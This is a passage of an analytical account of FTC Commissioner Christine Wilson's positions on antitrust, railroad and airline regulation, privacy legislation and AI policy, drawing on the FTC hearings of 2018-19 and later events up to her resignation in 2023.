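The attorneys general also drew on Hearing #1, where the economist Fiona Scott Morton had said that a dominant platform's real competition comes from tiny firms that might suddenly grow. Such firms barely affect the usual measure of concentration, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares. If a firm with 99.9 percent of a market buys one with 0.1 percent, the index rises by about 20 points, and the agencies' 2010 guidelines treated a rise of less than 100 points as unlikely to harm competition.

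Their real example was Facebook, which in 2013 bought Onavo, an app it marketed as security software that also collected data on what other apps people used. In that data, WhatsApp had 8.6 percent of traffic, against 13.7 percent for Facebook's own Messenger. In February 2014 Facebook announced that it was buying WhatsApp. This is a documented case of a platform using data to identify a rival, though not of the targeted discounting that Baker described.

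The attorneys general did not ask for break-ups or a new legal standard. The Disruptive Competition Project's *FTC Hearing #14* reports that Nebraska's attorney general, Doug Peterson, thought the consumer welfare standard could adapt to technology platforms. But according to Courthouse News, he also said the free market could not be relied on to supply the competition that antitrust law is meant to protect. In their written comments, the attorneys general asked for a presumption against a monopolist's purchase of any plausible future competitor. They also suggested requiring firms that settle merger cases to notify the FTC of later acquisitions, or get its approval, even when the deals are too small for the normal reporting rules.

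The FTC had already imposed such conditions on petrol stations, hospitals and funeral homes. As far as the attorneys general knew, neither federal agency had ever imposed them on a technology platform. On that point their request was consistent with Wilson's slogan, because they wanted platforms to get the treatment that other industries already received.

### Railroads and airlines

In May 2019, Wilson again argued for applying the same antitrust rules to all firms. In London on 28 June, she turned from antitrust to regulation. In *Remembering Regulatory Misadventures*, Wilson (2019) argued that Warren and others were reviving ideas that had failed when the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) regulated railroads and the Civil Aeronautics Board regulated airlines. The March speech had left a gap because railroads did have special rules, and Wilson now argued that those rules had hurt the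 public.

Congress created the ICC in 1887 and required railroads to charge "reasonable and just" rates without unjust discrimination. Farmers wanted protection from the only railroad near their land, while the railroads wanted an end to the secret discounts that undermined their cartels. Congress then repeatedly had to expand the agency's powers. In the 1960s the Southern Railroad developed a more efficient railcar and tried to cut its grain rates by 60 percent. The ICC refused to allow the cut because barges would lose business. Customers paid the higher rate for four years before the railroad won in the Supreme Court.

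The airline board usually refused to let a second carrier onto a route, and it rarely allowed price cuts. Congress deregulated the industry in 1978. The inflation-adjusted fare from New York to Los Angeles fell from $1,442 in 1974 to $268 in 2010, according to figures that Wilson took from Justice Stephen Breyer, who had worked on the reform as a Senate aide.

Wilson drew three lessons: simple rules become complicated in practice, a regulator needs a clearly defined problem, and even well-meant rules can cost consumers a great deal. She acknowledged that the Furman panel had thought it too early to conclude that digital markets needed utility-style regulation. She also credited Lina Khan, then a critic of the platforms, with admitting that separating platforms from other businesses might raise some prices.

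Wilson did not mention the FTC hearings in the speech. She relied on historians, economists, court decisions and old agency rulings, and did not respond to the attorneys general's comments from 17 days earlier.

Her history is strong evidence against letting an agency set prices or keep out competitors, and it gives good reason to worry about how a duty of fair treatment would work. It is much weaker evidence against separating platforms from the businesses that use them. The closest precedent for that part of Warren's plan was the Commodities Clause of 1906, which barred railroads from carrying most goods they produced. By Wilson's own account, the Supreme Court read the clause so narrowly that it applied to little beyond coal. The gains from deregulation that she cited came mainly from freeing prices, routes and entry, so they are little evidence of what an effective ban of that kind would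 have done.

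## Privacy, algorithms and AI after the hearings, 2019 to 2026

Wilson disliked regulation but made one large exception, for privacy. From 2019 she wanted Congress to pass a general privacy law, and in early 2021 she was open to the FTC writing privacy rules itself. She made no such exception for AI, which she thought the FTC could police with its existing powers. Several of the later arguments about privacy and AI had already come up at Hearings #7 and #12.

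### Algorithms at Hearing #7

The consumer protection panel at Hearing #7, in November 2018, saw little need for many new laws, according to *Summary of FTC Hearing #7* (2018) by Armstrong and Kim of the law firm King & Spalding. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, said Section 5 was broad enough to reach almost any consumer protection problem. Irene Liu of Checkr, a background-check company, pointed out that firms using algorithms already had to obey other laws, such as the one on credit reports. Marianela Lopez-Galdos of the CCIA, the trade group that hosted Wilson's speech the following March, opposed laws aimed at particular technologies, much as Wilson later did.

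Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also thought the FTC's tools were probably adequate, but he said the agency had to be assertive and ask hard questions of companies whose algorithms might be doing harm. The panelists disagreed about how to get the answers. Jeremy Gillula of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted enforcers to require disclosure. He thought the main obstacle was companies' fear of exposing trade secrets, more than the complexity of their software. Cate, who noted that many consumers ignore privacy notices, suggested that institutions keep records and produce them if somebody is harmed.

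Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, explained why algorithms can cause unintended harm. Programmers train a credit-scoring model on data rather than writing its rules directly, and if they tune it only for accuracy, it may treat some groups unfairly. Kearns wanted developers to build social goals into the algorithm because enforcement after the fact might not be enough.

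The experts disagreed about whether pricing algorithms could collude. Suppose two petrol stations face each other. Each buys petrol at $3.00 a gallon and sells 1,000 gallons a day at $3.20, for a daily profit of $200. A station that cuts its price to $3.15 might win all 2,000 gallons and earn $300 a day until its rival reacts. If the rival's software matches the cut within a minute, the first station sells 1,000 gallons again and earns $150 a day. Neither station then has much reason to cut its price, and the price can stay high without any agreement.

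Antitrust law punishes agreements between competitors, so it has trouble with a case like this. Law professor Maurice Stucke thought existing tools might fail when each firm adopts its pricing software independently, whether or not it expects prices to rise as a result. The economists Ai Deng and Kai-Uwe Kühn replied that it is technically hard to design software that colludes, and that such arrangements are unstable without explicit communication, particularly among three or more sellers. Another economist, Rosa Abrantes-Metz, said pricing algorithms are generally associated with more competition. When trading in financial instruments moved to exchanges, where algorithms are common, the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. But exchanges have many traders, so this example is weak evidence about two petrol stations.

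Joseph Harrington of the University of Pennsylvania proposed a flat ban on using algorithms to limit competition, with companies responsible for testing their own algorithms. An enforcer would then have to distinguish software that punishes a rival's price cuts from software that simply follows demand. All the panellists wanted more research.

### Wilson's reasons for a federal privacy law

Much of the argument at Hearing #12, in April 2019, was about notice and choice, the system under which a company publishes a privacy policy and treats people who use its service as having agreed to it. The law firm Wiley Rein reports in *Key Takeaways From the FTC's Hearing on Consumer Privacy* (2019) that industry representatives pushed heavily for this system, while academics and privacy advocates thought it no longer workable. Slaughter was sceptical because of the burden it puts on consumers. Nearly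 everyone wanted some kind of federal law, but they disagreed about whether it should override state laws, whether individuals should be able to sue, and whether to set rules in advance or punish harm afterwards.

Wilson had already said on 28 March 2019, before Hearing #12, that she favoured a federal privacy law, so her support cannot have originated with that hearing. She repeated her view to a House subcommittee on 8 May and explained it more fully on 28 October in a public conversation with Slaughter, published as the Brookings Institution's *The Role of the Federal Trade Commission in Privacy and Beyond* (2019).

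Wilson said her views had changed. In 2001 and 2002, when she worked for Muris, the FTC brought its early privacy cases against companies such as Eli Lilly and Microsoft, over false promises or careless handling of data. She still thought those were good cases, but said technology had since outpaced the thinking behind them and "we have found the edges of the FTC's authority". She argued that businesses needed predictable rules now that Europe had its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's privacy act was about to take effect, and that consumers could not see who collected their data or where it went. She also saw gaps in the existing statutes, since the federal health privacy law did not cover the health data her Fitbit collected.

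Wilson said that a paper by Cyril Ritter, an official in the European Commission's competition department, had helped to change her mind. It compared rules set in advance with enforcement afterwards, and working through it made her more comfortable with legislation. She also credited long conversations with Slaughter, Chopra and other colleagues.

Wilson did not cite the hearings among her reasons, even though the moderator, Cameron Kerry, had mentioned them in his introduction and again in the question she was answering. She brought them up only later, when she mentioned the broadband session in response to a question about internet providers. The hearings may still have influenced her indirectly. She said Slaughter was one of the first people she had heard argue that consumers cannot make all the decisions that privacy requires of them, and Slaughter had made a similar point at Hearing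 #12. Wilson now agreed that notice and choice was useful, "if at all", only in limited settings.

The two commissioners differed more over how far the FTC could go without Congress. In July 2019 the agency had settled a privacy case against Facebook for $5 billion. Slaughter dissented, partly because she wanted limits on what the company could collect, use and share. Wilson agreed that such limits were a good idea, but she doubted that the FTC had the power to impose them and did not want to "legislate for an entire industry" through one settlement. She had struggled over the vote, and chose immediate relief for users over years of litigation. Slaughter answered that nobody knows where the FTC's authority ends until the agency tests it in court.

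Wilson wanted Congress to decide what privacy rights people have and leave the FTC to fill in details through narrow rulemaking. Her model was the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, in which Congress required parental consent before websites collect data from children under 13 and the FTC worked out how parents could give it. She also wanted the FTC to be able to impose fines for first offences and to have authority over non-profits and telephone companies. She thought the federal law should override state laws and should not let individuals sue.

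### From market failure to rulemaking

In *Free Markets, Regulation, and Legislation*, a speech on 10 March to the Free State Foundation, a free-market think tank, Wilson (2020) tried to reconcile all this with her history of railroads and airlines. She retold both histories, then distinguished isolated misconduct, which the FTC can handle case by case, from markets that work badly throughout. She put privacy in the second group, because buyers cannot judge a product when they don't know what it does with their data.

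Wilson disagreed with the common argument that people who say they value privacy but give it away for very little cannot care about it much. In a 2015 survey by University of Pennsylvania researchers, 58 percent of respondents wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy could not share their information without permission. Other people had given up on protecting their data. Some mobile apps ask for more than 200 permissions, and people may sensibly decide that the effort is not worth their time.

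These two explanations call for different remedies. Clearer information would help people who misunderstand privacy policies but do much less for people who have given up because managing their data is too much work. Wilson put more weight on transparency in this speech than she had at Brookings. But she also wanted companies to assess and document their risks, which would protect people who never read a policy. She mentioned externalities, or costs that fall on people outside a transaction, but did not say which ones she had in mind.

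By August the pandemic had given her another argument for a privacy law. Wilson (2020) told a Senate committee in *Oral Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson, FTC* that work and school had moved online and that governments and businesses were using data on people's health and movements to trace infections. In a *Washington Post* poll, more than half of the smartphone users who could download a tracing app did not trust technology companies to keep a diagnosis anonymous. She thought a privacy law would build the trust that such tools need.

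She also repeated a constitutional argument from Brookings. The Fourth Amendment limits government searches, and courts applying it ask whether a person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Wilson said that if people come to accept that companies see everything, they no longer have that expectation and so lose the Fourth Amendment's protection against the government. She cited early research suggesting that the GDPR had reduced venture capital investment and entrenched the dominant firms in digital advertising, and asked Congress to avoid the same result. She did not cite the hearings in either 2020 text.

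Congress had not acted, and on 12 February 2021 Wilson went further, suggesting that the FTC might write privacy rules itself. *FTC Commissioner Wilson Signals Openness to Data Privacy Rulemaking* (2021), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, quotes her conference remarks as reported by Politico: "if Congress doesn't act, maybe we do spend that time". She was talking about a trade regulation rule, a binding, industry-wide FTC rule that defines particular practices as unfair or deceptive. Slaughter, by then acting chair, and Chopra already supported using that power for privacy. Wilson's only stated reason was Congress's failure to pass a law, and she did not commit to supporting a rule.

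### AI under existing law

Wilson took a different position on AI. When an audience member at Brookings asked about biased algorithms and targeted marketing, she replied that the FTC had long been looking at such problems and pointed to its report on big data, which Wiley Rein's *FTC Commissioners Give Key Insights on Privacy Views* identifies as one from 2016. She did not mention Hearing #7, which had covered the subject less than a year before. She also called a federal housing case against Facebook "concerning". Slaughter went further, describing biased automated decisions about credit, housing and jobs as an abuse of data that the FTC should prioritize.

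On 14 February 2022, in an interview with the US Chamber of Commerce, Wilson rejected regulation of AI and facial recognition. According to the National Law Review, she reasoned that these new technologies needed room to grow and that the FTC could meanwhile watch for abuses and use Section 5 against them. Her position was close to that of the panel at Hearing #7, but it is harder to reconcile with her own statements on privacy. A tenant rejected on the advice of scoring software usually knows as little about the software as a shopper knows about a website's use of data. If that ignorance justifies a privacy law, Wilson needed a further reason why it does not also justify rules on automated decisions, since the technology's novelty is at best a reason to wait.

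Four months later the FTC delivered a report that Congress had ordered on using AI against online harms such as scams, fake reviews and hate crimes. FTC staff found that AI worked fairly well where detection needs no context, as with illegal goods on sale. But it often misread context, could worsen discrimination and gave companies a reason to collect more personal data. The staff advised Congress to be cautious about requiring or relying on such tools, and recommended independent audits and human oversight.

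The commissioners approved the report 4–1 on 16 June 2022, with Phillips dissenting. According to JD Supra's account of the meeting, Wilson strongly supported the report's conclusion that Congress should avoid laws that require or pressure companies to use AI to detect harmful content. Her vote was therefore consistent with her opposition to regulation, even though the report was critical of AI.

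Wilson also filed a statement setting out her disagreements with the report. According to JD Supra, which treats her criticisms and Phillips's together, the two thought the report relied on academic articles, news reports and the work of current FTC employees, and that internet platforms had not been asked how well their tools performed. They objected that some of the negative findings were based on the tools' failure to remove every harmful post and did not weigh those misses against the time and money saved. Both also worried about free speech, because the report described "prebunking", or warning people about misinformation before they meet it, favorably, and some of the claims targeted might not be verifiably false.

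They also complained that companies following the report's advice might expose themselves to FTC enforcement. In 2021 the agency had brought a children's privacy case against OpenX, an advertising exchange that used human reviewers to classify websites. The FTC needed "actual knowledge" for a fine, and OpenX had it because of those reviewers. A company relying only on software might have escaped a fine. This is a fair objection to recommending human oversight without changing the incentive to avoid it.

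Khan (2022), in *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan Regarding Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation*, praised the staff for "extensive interviews with stakeholders, including government partners", but this does not answer the complaint about platforms. She mainly stressed that most of the harms were older than the internet but that newer technologies appeared to amplify many of them, sometimes by design. She wanted the FTC to study the business models behind this.

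### The break with Khan

Wilson and Khan had been at odds since the summer of 2021. On 1 July, two weeks after Khan became chair, the Democratic majority voted 3–2 to shorten the FTC's procedure for trade regulation rules. Among other changes, it put the chair or someone the chair picks in charge of hearings on a proposed rule. The majority said it was removing self-imposed steps that Congress had never required. Wilson and Phillips thought the change would reduce public input and make the process less neutral. The vote to withdraw the vertical merger guidelines followed in September.

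In November Wilson made her complaints in a speech to the American Bar Association called "The Neo-Brandeisian Revolution". Neo-Brandeisians, named after the judge Louis Brandeis, want antitrust law to limit concentrated economic power as such, and Khan was the best known of them. According to the law firm Kelley Drye, Wilson accused the new leadership of repeating the overregulation of earlier decades, ignoring limits set by Congress and the courts, shunning the agency's own staff, and creating confusion to keep its discretion. In an interview that week, which MLex reported in *FTC's Wilson expands on scathing critique of Khan*, she accused Khan of rejecting the FTC's tradition of bipartisan consensus and showing "disdain" for the concerns of staff.

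Kelley Drye, whose lawyers negotiate with the FTC and litigate against it, thought a later commission could undo nearly all of Khan's changes except the loss of experienced staff. Wilson disagreed with Khan about policy as well as conduct. In a speech the following April, entitled "Marxism and Critical Legal Studies Walk Into the FTC", she attacked Khan's camp for reorienting antitrust around harm to workers, according to a reply in The American Prospect that likened her position to the Chamber of Commerce's.

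### The surveillance proposal

On 11 August 2022 Khan, Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, who had taken Chopra's seat, voted to begin work on privacy rules, while Wilson and Phillips voted against. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022) was an advance notice, the earliest stage of a rulemaking, and proposed no rule text. In it, the FTC asked the public 95 questions, including how common errors in automated decisions are, whether companies should have to take specific steps to prevent them, and how the FTC should deal with algorithms that discriminate.

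The majority argued that case-by-case enforcement was not enough. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can fine one that breaks a trade regulation rule. With rules, companies would also know in advance what the law requires. Khan added that business models that reward endless data collection may have made unlawful practices widespread.

Wilson had accepted much of this. She had asked Congress for fines for first offences and had said that businesses needed predictability. In her dissent she again described privacy as a market failure. She objected to the method. She thought the 2021 changes had removed safeguards from the process, and that the notice treated many practices as unfair or deceptive that were well beyond anything the FTC had dealt with in its cases. She did not trust Khan to stay within the powers Congress had granted, and expected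 the courts to reject rules that went beyond them.

Wilson also warned that opponents of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bill that a House committee had approved 53–2 in July, might use the FTC's project as an excuse to stop it. Khan said the FTC could reconsider the project if Congress passed a strong law, and Bedoya promised not to vote for any rule that overlapped with the bill.

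In February 2021 Wilson said she was open to a rule if Congress failed to act. Eighteen months later Congress was closer to acting than it had been in years, so her vote against the proposal was consistent with at least that condition. The rule she could imagine in 2021 was also a narrow one under the old procedure, whereas the majority was now asking about most of the data economy under a new procedure.

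Wilson's allies did not always share her doubts about notice and consent. The FTC had asked when, if ever, consent is likely to be effective. The Free State Foundation (2022), which had hosted her speech on market failure, saw the question as biased against notice and consent, although Wilson had expressed nearly the same doubt at Brookings.

The bill never reached a vote in the full House. Californian politicians had separately objected that it would override their state's privacy law, a feature Wilson considered essential, so the bill's failure does not prove her right about the FTC's project. The FTC collected comments and held a public forum in September 2022, but it had not proposed a rule by the time Khan left in January 2025.

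### Resignation and later work

Wilson announced her resignation in the *Wall Street Journal* on 14 February 2023 and left at the end of March. She accused Khan of disregard for the rule of law and due process. Her main example was Khan's refusal to step aside from a case about a purchase by Meta, Facebook's parent company. Before joining the FTC, Khan had argued that the government should block the company's acquisitions.

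One of Wilson's last dissents concerned another proposed trade regulation rule, on subscriptions that renew unless the customer cancels. HBW Insight's *In Parting FTC Shot, Wilson Pins Negative Option Proposal To Democrat Majority* reports that she objected because the rule would also cover false claims about the product that had nothing to do with renewal. She had also objected to the surveillance proposal partly because of its breadth.

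Wilson has since become a partner at the law firm Freshfields. *Christine Wilson*, an undated speaker page from the technology trade show CES, lists her for a panel on AI policy and its consequences for American competitiveness, called "What's AI Got to Do with It? Views from the FTC & Industry". The page does not record what she said.
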